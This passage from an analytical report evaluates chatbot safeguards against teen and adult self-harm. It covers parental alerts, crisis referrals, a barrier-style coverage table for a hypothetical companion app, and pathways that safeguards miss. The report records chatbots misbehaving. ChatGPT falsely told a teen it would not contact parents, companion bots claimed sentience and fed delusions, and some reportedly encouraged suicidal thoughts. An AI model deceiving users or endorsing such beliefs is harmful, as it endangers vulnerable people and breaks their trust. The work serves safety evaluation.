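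Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then discloses a crisis for the first time may get little protection from the alerts.

OpenAI objects that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. It told Common Sense Media that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and it later updated a help page to mention the delay. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its conclusion.

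OpenAI's objection invalidates the results from the newly linked accounts, but not the rest. If an account had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert after an explicit disclosure, the activation delay can't be the reason. Common Sense Media doesn't give the number of accounts in each group, so it's hard to judge how strong the remaining evidence is. Its own explanation is also uncertain, because the accounts that did produce alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations but had also been linked for much longer, and the test can't separate the two effects. A family that links accounts during a crisis still faces the delay, which OpenAI now warns may last "up to a few hours".

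For the referral test, three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts before and after the launch, so the test didn't depend on linking time.

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific type of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
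| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Hotline referrals fell from 63% to 3% of replies to depression prompts, but only from 88% to 77% of replies to suicide and self-harm prompts. The share of suicide and self-harm replies with any resource stayed at 88%. The overall hotline referral rate of 23% therefore understates how often ChatGPT gave suicidal teenagers a hotline. Still, 12% of the suicide and self-harm replies included no resource, which is a serious failure.

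ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although the experts judged that none of them warranted one. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute behind the assessment, said in Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* that the referral rate in warranted cases should be 100%. A company could reach that figure by attaching a hotline to every reply, but teenagers would soon stop reading it, so tests need to count unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones.

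The more frequent advice to talk to a trusted adult could be an improvement, but other changes made the replies less useful in a crisis. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually about whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards, only 13% did. A chatbot that doesn't ask can't find out whether the teenager is in immediate danger or has an adult nearby.

The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences. The Los Angeles Times reported that the institute receives some industry funding, including from the OpenAI Foundation. The institute says funders have no control over its findings.

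### When an alert could make things worse

Unlike advice, an alert can bring help to a teenager who would never have asked for it. A parent who learns of the danger can stay with the teenager, make the home safer and call a doctor. This matters most for users who have already declined every referral. When OpenAI introduced parental alerts, it wrote that it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent.

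But the benefit reaches only families that set up the feature. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the public didn't know how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took or how often the system missed a case. As a hypothetical example, if a quarter of teenage users had a linked parent and the system caught 60% of serious cases among them, parents of 15% of teenagers in serious danger would receive an alert. Torney and Radesky also worry that parents will be reassured by a lack of alerts when the system isn't working.

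The most familiar objection is privacy. Strangers may read a conversation that the user thought was private, and the recipient of an alert learns something the user didn't choose to share. Leaving out the transcript limits the intrusion but gives a parent little to act on. Common Sense Media wants alerts to include the time and more details of the conversation. Adding the time would intrude little on the teenager's privacy, much less than quoting the conversation, and the parent would know whether the danger was an hour or a day old.

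Parental alerts are harder to get right when the home is unsafe. One character in the October test, a 14-year-old living with an abusive father, told ChatGPT that he would hurt her if it contacted him. The testers counted the absence of an alert as a failure. In a real case, alerting the father might have put her in more danger, and connecting her to a counsellor would have been better. Adam's Law allows for such cases by letting companies offer a crisis line instead of notifying a parent. Zuromski and colleagues note that nobody has studied how a chatbot could identify homes where involving a parent is dangerous. Each teenager on ChatGPT can link to only one parent or guardian, so an option to name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would help reviewers avoid alerting the wrong person.

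Alerts may also discourage people from disclosing anything. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parental notification among the barriers that keep suicidal teenagers from seeking help. A teenager who knows that a chatbot may report them can keep quiet or move to one that won't. No study has measured how often this happens, so it isn't known whether alerts save more people than they discourage from speaking up. Meta's policy of alerting parents in ambiguous cases will identify more teenagers in danger, but more teenagers will also learn that an offhand remark can start a family crisis.

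Telling teenagers before a crisis what triggers an alert and what the parent will see would be better, and more honest, than hiding the alerts. In one test conversation, ChatGPT told a teenager that it wouldn't contact their parents, although the account was linked and alerts were on. A teenager who discovers that this was false may trust neither the chatbot nor the next adult who offers confidentiality.

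Trusted Contact avoids several of these problems because adults choose the contact themselves and get a warning before anyone reads the conversation. But it only works for people who have someone to choose. In the November survey, 16.3% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Some of these people may have nobody to nominate, and a live handover to a counsellor would suit them better.

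Contacting the emergency services overrides the user's wishes more than any other option, and it confirms what many people fear about disclosing suicidal thoughts. It can be justified when someone is about to act and nobody else can reach them in time. When the danger is less urgent, the company should first offer help that the user can accept or refuse. Meta's 19,000 referrals show that a company can contact emergency services on a large scale, but they don't show how many of the people referred were in danger or were better off after the visit.

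## Building the coverage table

Engineers at oil platforms and nuclear plants use barrier analysis to work out which accidents each of their many protections would stop. They set out the chain of events leading to an accident and place each protection at the step it would interrupt. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) gives the example of an industrial fire. Inspections can catch corrosion before it causes a leak, and removing ignition sources can keep a leak from catching fire. Escape routes can save people once a fire has started, but even excellent ones can't stop corrosion from causing a leak.

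A coverage table lists a chatbot's safeguards in rows and the harm pathways in columns. Each cell records how the safeguard affects the pathway.

### The marks and the table

The main distinction comes from Sklet, who reserves the term "barrier function" for something that has a direct and significant effect on the accident when it works. Anything with at most an indirect effect is a "risk influencing factor". Testing a gas detector, for example, puts out no fires, but it makes the detector more likely to work. For chatbots, the four marks have these rules:

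- "Acts directly" means that when the safeguard works, a step in the pathway does not happen or goes into reverse, and nobody has to do anything more.
- "Acts indirectly" means that the safeguard changes the chance of something else stopping a step, such as another safeguard, a relative or the user's own decision to call someone.
- "No effect" means that every step could go ahead as before.
- "May worsen" means that there is a specific way the safeguard could make a step more likely, with at least some research, expert opinion or testimony behind it.

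A cell can combine "may worsen" with another mark, because the same safeguard can help one user and harm another.

The grade in brackets shows how strong the evidence about the step is. It does not cover evidence about self-harm itself, which no study of these safeguards appears to have measured. "Strong" means independent researchers have measured the step in public chatbots more than once. "Moderate" means the evidence comes from a single study, a simulation or a company's own tests. "Weak" means the evidence comes from reasoning, analogy or personal accounts, so "no effect (weak)" usually means nobody has looked for an effect.

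| Safeguard | Method information | Endorsement | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method refusal | Acts directly (strong) | May worsen (weak) | No effect (weak) |
| Anti-affirmation training | No effect (weak) | Acts directly (moderate) | May worsen (weak) |
| Break reminders | No effect (weak) | No effect (weak) | Acts indirectly (weak) |
| Time limits | No effect (weak) | Acts indirectly (weak) | Acts indirectly; may worsen (weak) |
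| Age assurance | Acts indirectly (weak) | Acts indirectly (weak) | Acts indirectly (weak) |
| Crisis referrals | No effect (moderate) | Acts indirectly (weak) | Acts indirectly; may worsen (weak) |
| Alerts to a parent or trusted contact | Acts indirectly (weak) | Acts indirectly (weak) | Acts directly; may worsen (weak) |

Pathways that involve delusions or secrecy would need columns of their own.

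### Cells that are open to dispute

Method refusal gets "acts directly" because the mark concerns the step in which the chatbot answers, and a refusal stops that step. The user can still look for the same information elsewhere, and the coverage calculation below addresses how much the refusal helps them.

Time limits and break reminders are marked "acts indirectly" for dependence, although they exist mainly to reduce it. Hours of use are not themselves a step in the dependence pathway, and a timer helps only if the user does something better with the free time. Time limits also get an indirect mark for endorsement, because chatbots' replies tend to get worse as a conversation goes on. They get no mark for method information, since a user can ask for it in the first minute.

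Crisis referrals and alerts both aim to involve other people, but only alerts act directly on dependence. A referral has no further effect unless the user follows it up. A parent or friend who reads an alert learns that something is wrong, which reverses the step in which people close to the user hear less and less. The coverage calculation again accounts for whether they respond well. An alert can also act indirectly on method information, because a parent who knows about the danger can lock away items that could be used for self-harm.

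The "no effect" entry for referrals on method information has better support than most other "no effect" entries. In the RAND-led test, many replies gave both risky information and a crisis resource, so including the resource did not keep the risky information out of those replies.

Anti-affirmation training is marked "may worsen" under dependence because a more empathetic chatbot may be harder to leave. A company can reduce that risk by separately training the chatbot not to claim a special bond with the user. That training belongs in its own row, marked "acts directly" under dependence.

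### How much a safeguard covers

A mark shows where a safeguard acts but not how often it succeeds. An alert that works perfectly for the few families who switch it on would still get "acts directly". A rough estimate of its coverage multiplies four shares:

effective coverage = reach × detection × delivery × effect

Reach is the share of dangerous cases in which the user has the safeguard. Detection is the share of those cases in which the system recognises the danger. Delivery is the share of recognised cases in which the response arrives in working order and in time. Effect is the share of delivered responses that interrupt the pathway.

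Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that has parental alerts. If 60% have a linked parent, alerts can be sent for 600 of them. If the system detects 80% of those cases, it sends 480 alerts, and if 90% of those arrive in time, 432 remain. If 30% of the timely alerts lead a parent to do something that helps, about 130 teenagers benefit. The effective coverage is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 13%, even though three of the four shares are at least 60%.

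The calculation also shows where an improvement would help most. A perfect detector would raise coverage only to about 16%, while advice that doubled the share of parents who respond well would raise it to about 26%. Coverage can never exceed the smallest of the four shares, so improving the other three cannot raise it above 30% while the effect stays at that level.

The middle terms correspond to parts of an industrial safety system. Sklet describes active barriers, which have to respond to a change, as a sensor, a decision and an action. Both a gas alarm and a chatbot alert can fail at any of these points. Sklet also lists response time as something to measure. In the October test of ChatGPT's alerts, one arrived three days after the first crisis-level disclosure, and counting it as a successful delivery would be misleading.

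The terms need to be adapted for some safeguards. For method refusal, detection means the model recognises a dangerous request. For a break reminder, it means the session runs long enough to trigger one. For referrals, delivery depends partly on what happens after the user says no. Nepal and colleagues measured this by counting refusals.

Each share has to come from the cases that remain after the previous step. A company that tests its detector on explicit messages will overestimate detection if most real users only hint. Effect is usually the hardest share to estimate, and Partnership on AI lists evaluating the outcomes that matter among the industry's unsolved problems. Parents who link accounts may be more attentive than other parents and might have noticed the danger anyway. The alert would then add less in their families than it would add in families that never set it up.

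### When two safeguards fail together

Most companies use several safeguards, but a second safeguard reduces misses only if it catches cases the first one misses. Suppose two safeguards each miss 20% of cases. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). But if the same risk detector triggers both and causes all their misses, they miss the same cases, and together they still miss 20%.

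A product might use one flag to show a crisis banner, switch to a more careful model and alert a parent. If a user writes that their family would be better off without them and the detector classifies the message as ordinary sadness, none of the three responses happens. They look like three layers of protection on a list of features, but they amount to one for this user because they all depend on the same flag.

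Safety engineers often explain layered protection with an image from the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes each barrier as a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through when the holes line up. If every safeguard relies on the same detector, their holes line up wherever that detector fails, so anything it misses can get past all of them.

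*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate stays at 10%, ten times that of a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

Real safeguards usually fall somewhere between these extremes. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) describes a common way to estimate the overlap, using a number called beta, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. If beta is one half, the two safeguards that each miss 20% would together miss about 11%. Norwegian petroleum regulations require barriers to be independent enough that a single fault cannot disable several important ones. A chatbot company could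 adopt the same rule.

Safeguards can also fail together when they use separate detectors. Two classifiers, for example, may overlook the same euphemisms if their developers trained them on the same examples. Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable technique can be more useful than a better one if it fails in different circumstances. For a chatbot, this could be a permanent button for reaching a person, which works whether or not the detector is triggered. Suppose a detector-based safeguard misses 20% of cases, and the button fails to help in 40%, independently of the detector. Together they would leave 8% of cases uncovered, while adding a second safeguard on the same detector would still leave 20%.

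### Safeguards that can make another pathway worse

Some users take a refusal as a rejection. *Beyond the Single Turn* drew on surveys of 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, followed by interviews with six of the users and ten of the professionals. Several users described a refusal as a break in a relationship. A chatbot that had seemed warm suddenly sounded like a company, and one user said it was like "losing a friend". Another said the first refusal made her feel ashamed. Gentler refusals that changed the subject did not always help, and she came to prefer blunt ones because she could at least tell what was happening.

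One of the professionals warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". This is why the mark under endorsement is "may worsen". The user may take the refusal as agreement that they are worthless or a burden, even though the chatbot has not said so.

The evidence for that mark is weak. Only 13 of the surveyed users had ever received a refusal. The refusals that the interviewed users described in most detail concerned alcohol and ageing, an online quarrel, and a prayer, not suicide methods. Users rated example refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, both close to the middle of a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Participants judged the long-term effects more favourably than the short-term ones, even though the researchers had taken the examples from news reports and Reddit posts, which lean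 towards bad experiences. One user who had been angry at the time later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help.

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, calls the problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and argues that a sudden refusal can leave a distressed user isolated. That is a good reason to change how chatbots refuse, but they should still withhold information about methods. Users in the interviews wanted the chatbot to blame its own limits instead of the user, and to let them keep talking.

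Generic referrals cause a similar problem. In the same interviews, a user who was told to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew that doctors existed. Another avoided the 988 line because she feared a police visit. A professional said giving only a phone number could make people feel the AI was "hanging up on them", though the professionals still generally favoured referrals as safer. A user who comes to see human help as dismissive or dangerous has another reason to stay with the chatbot, so referrals get "may worsen" under dependence.

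Users probably dislike the generic wording more than the referral itself. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 97.9% of the people whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support thought it should. But 81.2% of all participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and people who received more of them tended to report worse outcomes. One of the professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* suggested asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to try. This question adds one sentence to the reply and leaves the user with a choice.

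Some testimony supports the worry that alerts discourage disclosure. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an essay by the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal, quotes a woman who had lost her partner to suicide and credited ChatGPT with saving her life, partly because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police or alerting others. An alert might have brought her help or kept her from disclosing her suicidal thoughts. A psychologist interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* described clients who stopped confiding in her after she had to report their suicidal intent. She could often rebuild their trust over time, but doubted that a chatbot could. Neither account shows how often alerts discourage disclosure.

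A time limit can also take away support that a user cannot replace. One disabled user in the interviews said she used chatbots to save her energy for the people she could see. She said losing ChatGPT would leave her "more alone and more sad" rather than give her a full social calendar. This is only one account, but it describes a kind of heavy use that does not replace contact with other people.

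### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

The case against blunt limits would be much stronger if chatbots prevented suicides, and some users say that they do. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Without being asked about suicide, 30 of them (3%) wrote that Replika had stopped them from attempting it. These 30 were no lonelier than the other participants but more often reported depression (23% against 6%). Of the 30, 37% said that Replika had encouraged their relationships with people, 13% that it had displaced some, and the rest mentioned neither.

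The 3% doesn't measure how many suicides chatbots prevent, because the survey included no students who did not use Replika, and nobody can check what the 30 would have done without the app. The survey accepted only people who had used Replika for more than a month, so it missed those who had left after a bad experience and anyone who had died. On the other hand, some students may have had an experience similar to that of the 30 and not mentioned it. The data also date from late 2021, when Replika combined an early language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines when they used certain keywords. Today's companion chatbots may work quite differently. Elbarbary and colleagues cite the finding alongside a test of 29 commercial chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

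Later surveys also report benefits. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 79% of the 53 participants were satisfied with the conversation they described, but only four of the 53 had been actively suicidal at the time. Some had fallen out with the person they would normally have confided in. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, and people who felt a chatbot had helped them may have been more willing to take part.

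Varadarajan and colleagues asked about safety more directly. Of the 107 participants for whom staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges was very important, 61% said that AI helped with this often or almost every time. Participants with suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about as much benefit from chatbots as the others, but more harm. They were more likely to report that a chatbot had made harmful behaviour seem normal, discouraged them from talking to others or supported an unfounded belief. This does not show that the chatbots caused the extra harm, because people in greater distress may use chatbots or remember the conversations differently.

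Freedenthal believes the people who have told her that ChatGPT helped them, but she also mentions that a viral story of a rescue from a heart attack was a hoax. The testimony is too weak to give "talking to the chatbot" its own row as a safeguard, but it does justify checking, before a company cuts off a suicidal user, whether that user can get help elsewhere.

### Filling in the table for one product

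Suppose a small company runs a companion app called Pennon on another company's model. The supplier has trained the model to refuse to give information about self-harm methods and not to endorse suicidal thoughts. In the system prompt, Pennon's operator instructs each character to take the user's side. The app asks users for their age but does not verify the answer. A single risk detector triggers both a crisis banner and an alert to a linked parent, and known minors see a break reminder after three hours.

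The table covers Pennon's teenage users. Each percentage is a safeguard's effective coverage of the pathway it mainly addresses, calculated from invented shares. Age assurance has no row because its effect is already included in the reach of the features for minors. For example, the reminder's reach is 0.7 because 30% of the teenagers claim to be adults.

| Safeguard | Reach × detection × delivery × effect | Method information | Endorsement | Dependence |
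|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method refusal | 1.0 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.5 | Acts directly, 40% | May worsen | No effect |
| Anti-affirmation training | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | No effect | Acts directly, 20% | May worsen |
| Break reminder | 0.7 × 0.02 × 1.0 × 0.1 | No effect | No effect | Acts indirectly, 0.1% |
| Crisis banner | 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 | No effect | Acts indirectly | Acts indirectly, 3%; may worsen |
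| Parental alert | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 | Acts indirectly | Acts indirectly | Acts directly, 4%; may worsen |

Dependence is Pennon's weakest column, although three of Pennon's five safeguards target it. Together they cover at most about 7% of cases. The break reminder contributes almost nothing, because few sessions last three hours. The banner and the alert share a detector that misses 40% of cases, and almost nothing else in that column can help the users it misses.

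Buying a better detector that raised detection from 60% to 90% would bring the column to about 11%. With the old detector, persuading more families to link accounts would bring it to about 14% if alerts reached half of the teenagers instead of a fifth. Training the characters not to claim a special bond with the user would add a row that does not depend on the detector. If that training covered every user, the characters recognised 70% of the risky moments, the training held up in 90% of those, and it made a difference in 20% of the moments where it held up, the row would cover about 13% by itself.

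Endorsement has only one direct safeguard, with 20% coverage. Pennon's instruction to take the user's side weakens this safeguard, but the company can rewrite it without retraining the model. If the rewrite raised delivery from 80% to 95%, coverage would rise to about 24%. The bigger problem is that the model recognises only half of the hopeless remarks it should not agree with. Raising that share to 80% would bring coverage to 32%, even if the instruction stayed the same.

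Method information has the best figure, but the refusal that produces it is also marked "may worsen" under endorsement. Pennon should review its refusals from the point of view of a teenager who feels like a burden. If they end the conversation or sound like a reprimand, Pennon can use its system prompt to change how the characters refuse.

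## Pathways that current safeguards leave open

Pennon's table lists the company's existing safeguards, so it leaves out users who are in danger but never trigger one. Six such gaps matter for self-harm. In four of them, a safeguard exists but doesn't cover the user's situation. In the other two, users delay treatment because a chatbot gives them relief, or they lose a companion chatbot, and companies have almost no suitable safeguards for either.

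The table ranks the gaps by the strength of the evidence that they exist. Ranking them by how many people they harm would require following users for longer than anyone has so far.

| Gap, strongest evidence first | Nearest safeguard | Why it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk disclosed indirectly or gradually | Risk detector | No single message looks dangerous | Controlled tests by several groups |
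| Users outside the protected group | Teen version, trusted contact, app instructions | The user's account or app doesn't have it | Tests of apps and models; product rules |
| Beliefs that make death seem meaningful | Training against endorsement | The user states no plan or wish to die | Simulations and chat logs; only case reports link the beliefs to deaths |
| Secrecy and concealment | Parental alerts, advice to tell an adult | A request for secrecy need not mention danger | Surveys and a few tests; only case reports on the consequences |
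| Relief that delays treatment | None designed for it | Referrals and timers wait for a crisis or heavy use | Expert opinion, with some survey evidence against it |
| Loss of a companion | None designed for it | The company may no longer be in contact with the user | Mainly case reports |

### Risk disclosed indirectly or a little at a time

A student asks a chatbot for help with an essay and mentions that she slept badly. Over the next hour she adds that she has no appetite, has stopped answering her friends and has missed a week of classes. The chatbot helps with each request but never asks how she is, so she doesn't say more. No single message is alarming enough to trigger a detector.

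A detector that scores messages one at a time will miss a user whose risk shows only across several remarks, even if every score is sensible. As an invented example, suppose one user in 500 is at risk, and each of five remarks, such as mentions of poor sleep or poor appetite, is four times as common among users at risk as among everyone else. After one remark, the chance that the user is at risk is about 0.8%. If the remarks were independent, all five together would raise it to about 67%. Poor sleep and poor appetite often go together, so the real figure would be lower, but the five remarks would still be much stronger evidence of risk than any one of them.

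Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested how chatbots respond to remarks like these. They worked with three community mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. A scripted user sent the same 21 everyday messages each time, with five worrying remarks placed either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. For each scenario, two of the support workers set the weakest reply they would accept, which ranged from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. The table shows how often each model's last reply met that standard.

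| Model | Remarks together | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5's 3% partly reflects a demanding standard, because the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. The model still suggested some support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. Grok 4.3 did so in 31% and ignored the distress completely in 57%. The support workers expected almost as much when the remarks were spread out, so they would not excuse the weaker replies. The tests used APIs without system prompts and with the models' reasoning switched off, so the companies' own apps may do better.

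None of those remarks mentioned a crisis, such as a plan to die. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) included indirect signs of suicide risk in a much larger test, with 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The chatbots failed to respond adequately to indirect suicide risk in 52% of the cases where it came up. A system prompt that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures on indirect suicide risk stayed at 52%. The researchers counted a failure if a chatbot went wrong in any version of a scenario, so the rate for a single conversation is probably lower.

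Some of the chatbots saved their reasoning before each reply, and it suggests that they often fail to connect worrying details to a risk. In teenagers' opening messages, the reasoning left out the worrying detail only 1% of the time but mentioned it without making that connection 30% of the time. Identifying the risk didn't help much by itself. Across all the safety criteria, replies failed in 66% of cases when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, and 14% when it included a full plan. Similarly, Goel and colleagues found that telling models a social media post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer.

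Other studies also suggest that models respond less reliably when signs of suicide risk emerge over several messages. Peart and colleagues cite one in which three assistants intervened in 87.5% of cases when a single prompt contained all of a suicidal user's messages, but in only 50% when the messages came over five turns. The single prompt also included an instruction to consider every earlier statement, which may explain part of the difference. In *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test on Chinese group chats between people, models recognised suicide attempts poorly until they were given most of the conversation. By contrast, in Nepal and colleagues' tests, every conversation in which a simulated user openly stated suicidal thoughts contained a referral.

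It is less clear how closely these simulations match real conversations. Zuromski and colleagues say that teenagers tend to hint and to reveal things over several sessions, but none of the evaluations in their review had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the nearest safeguard, called safety summaries. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The work also covers only acute scenarios,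 so a student who mentions lost sleep and missed classes may never say anything that triggers a note.

Zuromski and colleagues recommend detectors that combine signals over the whole conversation history. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because a company would have to keep notes on the moods of many people who have never mentioned suicide. More users would also face unwanted questions, and Morrin warns that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive and drive people away. But a company can match the response to the strength of the evidence. Asking a tired student how she has been coping does little harm if she is fine, so a chatbot can reasonably ask after far fewer hints than would justify messaging her parents.

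Even a good detector will miss some people at risk. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. Morrin adds that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

### Users outside the protected group

Some people go through the steps that a safeguard could interrupt, but it doesn't reach them because of their age, account or app. Reach is therefore zero for them in the coverage calculation, however well the other parts work.

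Trusted Contact has no one to alert when an adult has nobody to nominate. OpenAI bases the feature on expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide, yet it offers the least to the most isolated people. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* also reports that the feature is available in most countries, but not all. The obvious alternative is a live handover to a counsellor, which works only if somebody funds enough counsellors to answer.

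Teenagers can also fall outside the protections meant for them. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 test, testers registered accounts with adult ages and then behaved like teenagers over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI's system also considers how old an account is and when people use it, so it may do better with real teenagers than with testers' accounts. Still, a child who states their age shouldn't have to wait for the system to predict it from their behaviour. A company could apply the teen protections after such a statement until the user verifies their age, though this would inconvenience adults who were joking or writing fiction.

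The gap between companion apps and general-purpose assistants is much wider. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, led by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, analysed 960 simulated 20-turn conversations held through the products' public interfaces. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts or were already planning suicide. Coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4% in the companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and 82.9% in the general-purpose assistants. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the assistants.

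The three Character.AI characters tested recognised risk less often in conversations about a suicide plan than in those about suicidal thoughts, even though a plan should make the danger easier to recognise. Depending on the character, they fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. A single OpenAI model judged every conversation, and it may have been stricter with explicit material. This is unlikely to explain the overall difference between companion apps and the safest assistants, because that difference is so large.

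However, choosing a general-purpose assistant over a companion app does not guarantee safety. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% contained at least five harmful behaviours.

Third-party apps can also be less protected than a developer's own, as the RAND-led test of APIs suggested. Open-weight models are harder still to protect because anyone can download one and run it at home, with no operator to detect danger, send an alert or update the instructions. Users can also change the model itself. When Goel and colleagues suppressed refusal directly in open-weight models, the models engaged more with people's disclosures, but their replies were not more reliably safe.

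Laws leave similar gaps. Peart and colleagues note that the duties on companion chatbots in California and New York apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so they don't cover gradual or indirect distress. In the UK, the Online Safety Act's narrow definitions have so far not covered general-purpose assistants.

For third-party apps, suppliers could, at little cost, include clinician-written instructions by default and require a reason to remove them. Goel and colleagues found that such a protocol lowered both risk and refusals. Some legitimate products, such as tools for training crisis counsellors, would need exemptions, and longer instructions make each request slightly more expensive. Suppliers can't impose these instructions on people who run open-weight models privately. The only built-in protection for those users is the model's training, which they can weaken.

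### Beliefs that make death seem meaningful

A user who believes a chatbot is conscious and loves them may come to think of death as a way to join it. Another may believe they have a mission that requires a sacrifice. These users might not feel hopeless or say they want to die, and may instead use words such as "reunion" or "crossing over". A chatbot that treats such language as romance or fantasy can strengthen the belief without discussing suicide.

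*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a belief could grow. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The chatbot agrees with an unusual idea and sounds confident, so the user takes its reply as outside confirmation. The user then states the idea more firmly, and the chatbot adapts to that. If the user is also withdrawing from others, fewer people are around to disagree.

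In 300 short simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa. But the same older model, GPT-4o-mini, played both sides, and some versions of the chatbot had instructions to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that such a loop is possible, but it doesn't show that the loop is common in ordinary conversations.

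The real chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected show some of the same steps. In 18 of the 19 users' logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. These users had all shown signs of delusions, so the rates don't apply to everyone who flirts with a chatbot.

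Evidence for the last step, from the belief to self-harm, comes only from case reports. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) lists several press reports. One concerns a Belgian father who came to think of sacrificing himself to limit climate change. The chatbot reportedly romanticised being reunited with him and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. In another, which appears to describe the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, a chatbot reportedly encouraged him to "come home". Such reports can't show whether the chatbot created the belief, strengthened it or merely repeated it.

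The closest safeguard is training models not to endorse self-harm, but it depends on the model recognising that the user is talking about death. Some chatbots apparently failed to recognise this when a simulated girl wanted to join her AI friends in eternity. Dohnány and colleagues point out that filters on deployed chatbots target openly harmful content, such as explicit suicidality, and are poor at detecting a belief that grows over many messages. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human don't contradict a belief that it is conscious.

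Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots never claim sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. This would remove part of what reinforces users' delusions, and OpenAI already has similar rules for teenagers. The drawbacks would mostly affect role-play, fiction and people who enjoy a chatbot companion without being deluded. A sudden change in the chatbot's manner could also feel like a bereavement to users who are already attached.

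Developers could also train chatbots to ask what a user means. Someone who hopes to see a dead parent again may just be religious, in which case a crisis banner would be insulting. The chatbot could ask whether they are thinking about dying now. A believer could then explain, and a person in danger could say so in words that other safeguards can detect.

### Secrecy and concealment

People often confide in chatbots because they don't expect them to repeat what they say. A Replika user quoted in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026) felt there was no risk of it telling anybody. That belief is fairly accurate about friends and family, but the company may store conversations, have staff review them or try to sell them, as Character.AI's original bankruptcy plan showed.

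Confiding in a chatbot becomes a pathway to harm when the chatbot helps the user hide a danger from other people. It may promise confidentiality, suggest ways to hide the signs of an illness or injury, or argue against telling a parent. Relatives then see less of the problem, and the user is left discussing it only with the chatbot.

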